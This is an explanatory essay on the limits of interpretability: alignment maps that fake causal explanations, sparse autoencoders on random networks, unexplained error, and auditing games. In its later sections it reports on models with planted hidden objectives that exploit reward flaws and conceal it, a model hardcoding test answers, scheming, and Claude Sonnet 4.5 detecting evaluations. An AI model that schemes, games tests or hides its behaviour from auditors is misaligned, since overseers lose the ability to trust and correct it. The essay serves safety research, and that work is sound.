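Obfuscation partly supports this plan, because whoever scrambles a program starts with a readable version, which an observer who is present can read too. But training never produces a readable version of what a network learns. The observer would have to recognise each new structure as it forms in the weights, and ARC doesn't yet have a method for this. The plan also requires access to training, so it can't be used by an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights, or by a developer who suspects that somebody altered the network after training.

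## Whether the mapping from network to explanation can do the network's work

An explanation is stated in terms of variables such as "the badge is valid", but a network contains only activations. To test the explanation, researchers need a mapping between the two. They often train this mapping, which makes it a black box too. A powerful enough mapping can compute a variable on its own, and the researchers will then credit the network with a calculation that the mapping did.

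### Interchange interventions

In their theory of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues treat an explanation as an algorithm whose variables a researcher can change. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base but gives one variable the value it has on the source. The researcher then runs the network on the base, but replaces the activations that correspond to that variable with their values on the source. The two outputs should match.

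In the door network, suppose the base input is badge 7 with the right PIN, the source input is badge 3 with a wrong PIN, and the variable to swap is "the badge is valid". The algorithm opens the door when given the valid badge from the source and the right PIN from the base. The network also opens it, because copying a = 1 from the source gives b = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1. Causal scrubbing swaps activations that are equivalent under the explanation. An interchange intervention can also swap activations that should differ, which tests whether the output changes as predicted.

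Because real networks usually spread a variable over many units, researchers transform a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates and transform the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls this reversible transformation an alignment map. Distributed alignment search trains the map by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The score is the share of swaps on new inputs for which the outputs match. The original method allowed only rotations, which are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

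### A map that multiplies

In an invented example, a network receives two nonzero integers, x and y, and outputs whether their product is positive. The first layer copies x and y, and the second layer computes the answer from them. A researcher wrongly believes that the first layer computes the product, m = xy, and that the second layer only checks its sign.

If the researcher trains a decoder to read m from the first layer, the decoder can learn to multiply and so get m right every time, even if the network has no second layer and only passes its input along. Researchers already knew that probes, small models trained to read a property from activations, have this problem. Interventions looked like a solution because a swap has to change what the network itself does.

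But an alignment map can multiply too. Suppose it turns (x, y) into (xy, y), and turns (m, y) back into (m/y, y). With a base of (2, −5) and a source of (4, 5), the test goes like this:

1. The map turns the base into (−10, −5) and the source into (20, 5).
2. The researcher replaces the base's product with the source's, which gives (20, −5).
3. The map turns this back into (20/−5, −5), or (−4, −5).
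4. The second layer receives −4 and −5 and reports "positive", as the researcher's algorithm predicts.

This works for every base and source, so the explanation scores 100 per cent, although the first layer computes nothing. The map multiplies on the way in and divides on the way out. Without the map, swapping x alone would give (4, −5) and the answer "negative", which is wrong. No rotation of the two numbers passes every test either.

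*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that even exact agreement under interventions does not establish where a network represents a variable. In the example, the network computes the sign of the product, but one layer later than the explanation claims.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that the problem is much worse if the map has no limits. Any algorithm that gives the right answers for a task can then match any network that does the task, with a perfect score, under five conditions:

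- The possible inputs form a list, even if it never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give every variable in the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
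- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable, though they acknowledge that the second and third can fail in some networks. They proved that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet the second, if one ignores rounding.

The proof relies on a map that acts as a lookup table. The map first encodes the whole input in every coordinate, which is possible because a single real number can take more values than there are inputs. After a swap in the example, one coordinate encodes (4, 5) and the other encodes (2, −5). No single input produces that combination, so the map can detect the swap, look up the algorithm's answer and output unused activations that make the rest of the network give that answer.

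With such a map, even a network whose second layer reports only whether x is positive can give the right answer on every swap between different inputs. Real inputs are whole numbers, so the map can send each swapped combination to a fraction, positive or negative as the algorithm requires. On ordinary inputs the network is still wrong whenever y is negative, which is why the theorem requires a network that solves the task. A score that counts only swaps doesn't include those mistakes.

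The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it or that a map trained on some inputs will work on others.

### Tests on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and measured how well they did on new inputs. Their flexible maps were neural networks with reversible steps. In the first task, a small network received four vectors and had to output whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. With rotations, the score for the obvious algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the two comparisons were easier to find in earlier layers. With a flexible map, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible map scored over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50 per cent.

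The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names recur. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100 per cent at every stage, including before training. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet flexible maps still matched them to the algorithm, and the match was better before training than after.

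These results go beyond the theorem, since the untrained networks don't solve the task. But when Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on versions of the largest model trained from five random seeds, they found no good map for one version that had learned the task. They suspect they trained the map poorly. In the task with four vectors, they also tried an algorithm that stores an exact copy of the first vector, and every kind of map scored about 50 per cent. A flexible map could fit over 99 per cent of 1,000 training examples for this algorithm, but no more than 55 per cent of 1.28 million. It probably had too little capacity to memorise that many.

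In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the formula "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and others to use "Q and (P or R)", where P, Q and R are comparisons. The two formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. With rotations in the second layer, the formula a network had been trained to use scored nearly perfectly, while the other scored about 75 per cent in networks trained on the first formula and 65 per cent in those trained on the second. With flexible maps, both formulas scored nearly perfectly, so the scores no longer showed which algorithm a network had learned.

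*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this result with an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. The usual answer is to restrict which mappings count, and interpretability researchers have to choose a restriction too.

### Feature dictionaries from random networks

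A sparse autoencoder also learns a mapping, from activations to features. Lucius Bushnaq's network that draws animals raised the worry that these features come from the data. Three groups have tested this by giving a language model random weights and checking whether an autoencoder still finds equally good features.

In a comment on the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, Sam Marks reported worse features from a randomised network. Marks had run the test with Aaron Mueller and David Bau on the multilayer perceptrons of Pythia-70m. In the randomised model, the most interesting features each responded to a single token, such as "man". Most features were active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and had no obvious pattern. When the team kept the trained embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and randomised everything else, the best features each responded to a few related tokens,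 such as "make", "makes" and "making".

Marks also reported that two dictionaries learned from the same trained model had a similarity above 0.95 out of 1, while a dictionary from the trained model and one from the randomised model scored below 0.3, a figure he gave from memory. This test may not work for larger models, because two dictionaries can differ a lot even when they are learned from the same network. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared dictionaries of 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the features recurred when the random seed changed.

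Anthropic had run a version of the test in 2023 on its one-layer transformer. Adam Jermyn, who worked on it, recalled that the features were much less interpretable when the transformer's weights were random. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that Anthropic's automated scores were similar for the trained and random networks. He remembered the trained network doing better only after a correction for features that respond to a single token.

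Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature, an AI model wrote a description based on examples, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and randomised versions. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, and the scores dropped almost to chance. In smaller models, the trained version scored more clearly above the randomised ones, which fits what Marks and Jermyn reported.

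The disagreement is mostly about what to measure. A randomised network computes nothing useful, but it passes its input along, and each token still has a recognisable effect on the activations. For example, one feature from a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to the word "small". Such a feature gets a high score because it is easy to describe, but a person who looks at it learns nothing about the network.

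Heap and colleagues found that a second measurement did separate the trained networks from the randomised ones. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, where features can respond to a subject such as economic development, but tended to stay low in randomised models. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has learned something from a trained model. They don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

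*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the dictionary instead of the network. In its baselines, either the features' directions or their activation patterns stay random. These partly random dictionaries scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 when used to classify text, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit what a model does. On artificial data with known features, three of four types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features but accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. These results support Bushnaq's point that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well without containing the variables behind them.

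### Limiting and testing the mapping

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can't multiply two activations together, and rotations identified the right formula in the networks whose algorithm was known. But this remedy assumes that networks represent variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small recurrent networks that clearly do not, though in August 2025 it reported no known causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained language model.

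*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, by combining causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps increase this risk. In one task, they could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations failed altogether on some harder tasks, so the paper recommends using flexible maps when simple ones fail, with strict checks for false pathways.

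*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets a tighter limit, allowing only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. Without this limit, a linear map could amplify a signal too weak to affect the network's output.

Researchers could also penalize the map for its length in bits, as some did with probes. This would rule out the lookup table in the proof, but the map that multiplies has a very short formula, so its penalty would be almost zero. It would make more sense to compare how many bits it takes to specify the variable from a layer and from the raw input, and credit the layer with the difference. Multiplying x and y takes the same formula in both cases, so the first layer gets no credit. In the door network, computing the variable from the badge number requires specifying which of ten badges is invalid, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Unit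 A's output already reflects which badge is invalid, so its credit would be 3.3 bits. For a large network, nobody knows how to find the shortest formula, and Sutter and colleagues note that the earlier debate about probes never produced an agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy.

Testing on held-out inputs can catch maps that memorise, depending on which inputs the researcher holds out. In the main experiment on names, the test sentences were new but reused the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, they could no longer match the untrained 410-million-parameter model to the algorithm. The trained model still scored perfectly with a flexible map and fairly well with a linear one. This is good evidence that the trained model had learned something general about names. However, the map that multiplies would pass any held-out test, because multiplication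 works for all numbers. In the task with four vectors, the test inputs were also new, and the untrained network still scored over 80 per cent.

Comparing the result with an untrained network catches more of these cases. If a layer with random weights preserves x and y, a flexible map can multiply them there too, and equal scores would show that the trained layer's score didn't depend on what it had learned. In the language-model experiments, the eight-layer map scored almost the same before and after the model was trained, so its score was no evidence of learning. The linear map's score rose roughly with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for linear representations, but they could not justify that inference formally, and the linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

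The comparison also depends on how the researcher makes the random network. Heap and colleagues tried the Pythia models' starting weights and new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several measures, the networks with new random weights resembled the trained model more closely, perhaps because training changes the overall size of the weights. A researcher who compares a trained model only with its starting weights may therefore attribute to learning a difference that comes only from the size of the weights.

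## How much a network does in the parts left unexplained

Explanations of language models leave part of the model unexplained, even when the mapping is sound and the test results are good. Researchers disagree about how small that part must be before they can ignore it.

### The gap between two models

In a 2023 dialogue, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind about how much a network does in the parts left unexplained. Their figures are dated, since they concern the models and methods of that time. Greenblatt asked how well an explanation would predict ordinary web text if it replaced the model. On his scale, 100 per cent is the full model's performance, and 0 per cent is that of a baseline that uses only how common each word or pair of words is. He estimated that any score under 98 per cent would reduce GPT-4 to the level of its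 predecessor, GPT-3.5, though he said he should double-check the numbers.

A hypothetical example shows why the threshold is so high. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 6.00, the older model 2.08 and the newer model 2.00. The newer model improves on the baseline by 4.00 and the older one by 3.92, which is 98 per cent as much. An explanation of the newer model that scores 90 per cent has a loss of 2.40. It might cover only grammar, common phrases and facts that the older model had also learned, in which case anything that makes the newer model more dangerous is in the missing 10 per cent. The explanation might also cover some of the new abilities, but nobody could tell from the score.

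Nanda called this a compelling point, but he doubted GPT-4 was slightly better at everything. He thought much of the difference that matters for safety came from a few crucial places where GPT-4 was right and GPT-3.5 was wrong. In the made-up example, the difference of 0.08 could come from one word in 50, if the loss on each of those words fell by 4. Researchers could then focus on those words and ignore most of the rest. They would still need to check those words separately, because an explanation with an overall score of 99 per cent could miss half of them. Nanda expected anyone who wanted to prove a model safe by listing all its features would have to explain about 99.9 per cent.

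Nanda also suspected that clumsy experiments caused part of the shortfall. Replacing a component can push activations outside their usual range or disrupt other components that normally compensate for it. The sceptics asked why he blamed the experiment when the explanation might be wrong in some important way. They discussed retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which might correct the out-of-range activations.

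Nanda's best example of a well-explained component was an attention head in GPT-2 Small that Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing had studied. The head does copy suppression, meaning it lowers the score of a word the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. After "Please pass the salt and", such a head could lower the score of "salt", making "pepper" more likely. When the researchers restricted the head to copy suppression, it kept 77 per cent of its effect on the loss across ordinary text. When they also reduced its query to the part they thought mattered, it kept 30 to 40 per cent.

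Nanda was encouraged because the researchers looked at random cases in which the head helped most and found mostly variants of copy suppression. The sceptics replied that the more specific account, which explained 30 to 40 per cent of what the head contributed, was incomplete and that the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability". These percentages describe one head, so they aren't directly comparable with the 98 per cent for a whole model.

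### What the remainder could contain

Greenblatt was mainly worried about scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while pretending to cooperate. If researchers explain only some of a model's components, the scheming could be in the others. The risk depends on how they choose the components and on how many of them would reveal the scheming. Suppose researchers explain a random 90 per cent of the components. If only one component reveals the scheming, they have a 10 per cent chance of missing it, but if any of twenty would reveal it, they will almost certainly find one. In practice, though, researchers explain the components their tools handle well rather than a random sample, and scheming may involve the others.

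Greenblatt thought that even explaining every component might not rule out scheming. He imagined a huge program with understandable variables, in which each step makes sense on its own. Unless the program was very cleanly organised, which he thought very unlikely, the steps might still combine to produce scheming in a way nobody had foreseen. ARC's requirement that the pieces be unable to coordinate addresses the same danger. Greenblatt therefore doubted that evidence from interpretability would ever lower his estimate of the odds that a model is scheming by more than a factor of ten. A reduction of that size would lower a 20 per cent probability to about 2.4 per cent.

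He was more hopeful about finding scheming than about ruling it out. A researcher with a partial explanation of a model might construct an input on which the model tries to take over, and that would be strong evidence of scheming regardless of what the explanation had missed.

A partial explanation might still rule some things out. ryan_greenblatt and colleagues mention that people could already rule out problematic thinking to a considerable degree by reading a model's written reasoning, without understanding much about the model. Perhaps researchers could do the same with a dictionary of features. Greenblatt saw no particular reason to expect the interesting computation to be in the features rather than the residual, but he wanted people to test the idea. One test would be to train a model to adopt a sad tone whenever a text contains incorrect code, then see whether someone could discover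 this condition from the model's internals.

A commenter on the dialogue proposed a more precise way to rule out influences on part of a network. Researchers could look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines what that part does. Anything else could then affect the part only through those variables, even if nobody understood how the part worked. In the door network, unit B receives only a and p, and the year affects neither. A researcher can therefore rule out any influence of the year on B without knowing what B computes, and follow the other routes from the year to the door, which lead to unit C. In a real network, the variables would determine the part only approximately. The commenter thought 99 per cent was a reasonable everyday standard, but that a standard much closer to 100 per cent might be necessary where a lot of information is involved.

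### Measurements of the remainder

*Cross-Layer TopK*, published in November 2026, trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers. The transcoder had 32,768 features per layer, and 360 features across all layers were active for each token. On average, the features left 27 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

In a version with ten active features in every layer, the error was between 5 and 12 per cent in the first few layers, over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19, and under 4 per cent in the last layer. Letting the transcoder use more features in the middle layers lowered the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. These figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, almost all of which were the first token of a text.

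Larger dictionaries reduce the error slowly. Doubling the number of features removed about 11 per cent of the error, which would bring 27 per cent down to about 24. At that rate, halving the error would take a dictionary 76 times as large. This extrapolates far beyond the range the researchers tested, which was 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer.

The same researchers built attribution graphs for 100 prompts on which the model predicted the next token correctly. The average completeness score was 0.902, so error nodes supplied only about a tenth of the input to the most influential nodes. But the average replacement score was 0.617, which means 38 per cent of the influence on the answer started in error nodes. Small gaps accumulate along a path, so if features supply 90 per cent of the input at each of five steps, a researcher can trace only 59 per cent (0.9⁵) of the influence back to the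 prompt.

A smaller error doesn't guarantee a better graph. One of the rival transcoders had the largest error, 32 per cent, but the second-highest replacement score. It used 452 active features per token instead of 360, so there were more paths through features.

These scores apply to the full graphs, but people usually read pruned ones. In one graph by Ameisen and colleagues, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes kept and 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by the default setting. They also regard the labels people give to features as a major source of error, because a label is usually much too coarse to predict exactly when its feature will be active. The scores don't include this error, since a feature counts as explained however rough its label is.

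None of these figures is a percentage on Greenblatt's scale. The closest is probably from Ameisen and colleagues, whose replacement model, without error nodes, predicted the same next token as the original model 50 per cent of the time. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the replacement would probably do better on ordinary text. Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with a standard of 98 per cent.

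Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the error consists of. For autoencoders on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they tried to predict each error from the activation the autoencoder was reconstructing. A linear formula fitted to 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000 predicted about half of the variance in the error, although the share ranged from 15 to 72 per cent between autoencoders. The size of the error was easier to predict, and in most cases 70 to 95 per cent of its variance could be explained. Large autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

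Engels and colleagues think the linearly predictable part of the error includes features that the autoencoder has not yet learned. That part shrank as the dictionaries grew. In the middle layers they studied, the rest of the error stayed about the same size as long as the number of active features was roughly constant. When they trained new autoencoders on this nonlinear part, the reconstructions were worse and the features harder to interpret. If the pattern holds for larger dictionaries, increasing their size alone will never eliminate the error, and the slow improvement on Qwen will eventually stop.

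When Engels and colleagues replaced activations with reconstructions, each part of the error, including the nonlinear part, raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. Researchers can use a formula that predicts the error to find where the dictionary fails, but the formula doesn't explain what the network does with the information the dictionary missed.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

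An auditing game tests more directly whether partial explanations are good enough to find something harmful. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other people try to discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four investigating teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

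People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they remember the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents investigated the model instead. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early guess, so the researchers ran many at once and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to finding the objective.

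The data search makes these results harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's interpretability team noted in a footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that the data included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a fancy search for them. The team doubted that this would work on a model whose bad behaviour had arisen naturally.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test. They trained copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They taught each behaviour in two ways, using either sample conversations or invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to stop the models from confessing, and trained one model for each combination, 56 in total. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5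 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses in each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. Adding a black-box tool, which doesn't look inside the model, helped most, raising the success rate to 58.0 per cent. With this tool, a second AI wrote many varied openings of texts, and the model under investigation continued them. White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped mainly on the easiest models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the agent's success rate by more than three points.

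Features helped in some cases. With one of the models that secretly opposed AI regulation, the agent using chat discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance, asked about them and succeeded in 8 attempts. However, it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped the agent discover another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent discovered it by having the model write the next message from an imaginary user. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on that clue.

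A failed audit doesn't show that the behaviour was in the unexplained part of the network. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers in the tests. The autoencoder identified a relevant clue, features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't discover the cheating. The autoencoder tool also used only 50 generic prompts, so even if a dictionary contained a feature for the hidden behaviour, investigators wouldn't see it unless one of those prompts activated it.

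Greenblatt gave a reason in 2023 to distrust tests of this kind. If the people who plant the behaviour are allowed only a simple method, such as ordinary fine-tuning, the behaviour may be much easier to find than natural scheming. If they are allowed any method, they can optimise the model to defeat the investigators' tools, including tools that would have caught a natural schemer. He didn't see how to design a test that was neither too easy nor too hard.

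Later results support his worry about easy tests. The average success rate in AuditBench ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 per cent depending on how the researchers trained the models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make planted behaviour easier to find than behaviour that emerges more diffusely. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), black-box audits of models with planted biases tended to succeed when the models readily put their bias into words (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect). The result of an audit can therefore depend as much on how researchers planted the behaviour as on the investigators' tools.

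Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviour that they had not planted. Their system searches for unexpected behaviour in language models and tests explanations of it by editing the prompt. Agents with tools that read activations predicted the effects of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. Using unplanted behaviour answers Greenblatt's objection, but the agents started from behaviour that the system had already found, so the results do not show how well the tools would work on a model that was hiding something.

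### Judging explanations by their use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to stop using the size of the remainder as its main measure of progress. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and later felt that it had learned little from watching the reconstruction error fall. A perfect reconstruction would have been fantastic but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how low the error had to be or what a slightly lower error would let people do. The team thinks the error shows "no signs of going away". It also thinks the error contains more than interference, since larger dictionaries keep finding new concepts in what used to be error.

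The team now judges methods by proxy tasks, such as finding a planted objective. These tasks are measurable on current models and stand in for a goal with future ones. The team pictures a network as having some legible structure that drives the main behaviour and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It is willing to ignore the tail or put limits on its effects, and accepts that its understanding will be incomplete.

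The main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests recorded no misaligned behaviour because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested real use, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers had found a flaw in the tests without explaining most of the network. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple subtraction.

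In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda drew a similar lesson from his team's experiments. Autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarized Nanda's view in 2025 by calling the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

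Usefulness is a good standard for methods that find problems, because a problem is real whatever else the explanation leaves out, but it is a weaker standard for showing that there are none. If the rate for Sonnet had stayed at zero after the subtraction, the model could have been well behaved or could still have recognised the tests. The positive result also needed checking, because the direction the researchers subtracted might have included concepts related to misalignment, and removing them might have caused the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team considered this possibility and thought it unlikely.

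The team also warns against trusting proxy tasks too much. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. One commenter objected to the emphasis on foreseeable benefits, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be useful. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed, and would welcome it as one approach among several. But Nanda now thinks that reverse-engineering a whole model to be sure it contains no deception is too narrow a goal. Greenblatt had this use of interpretability in mind when he demanded that so little be left unexplained.
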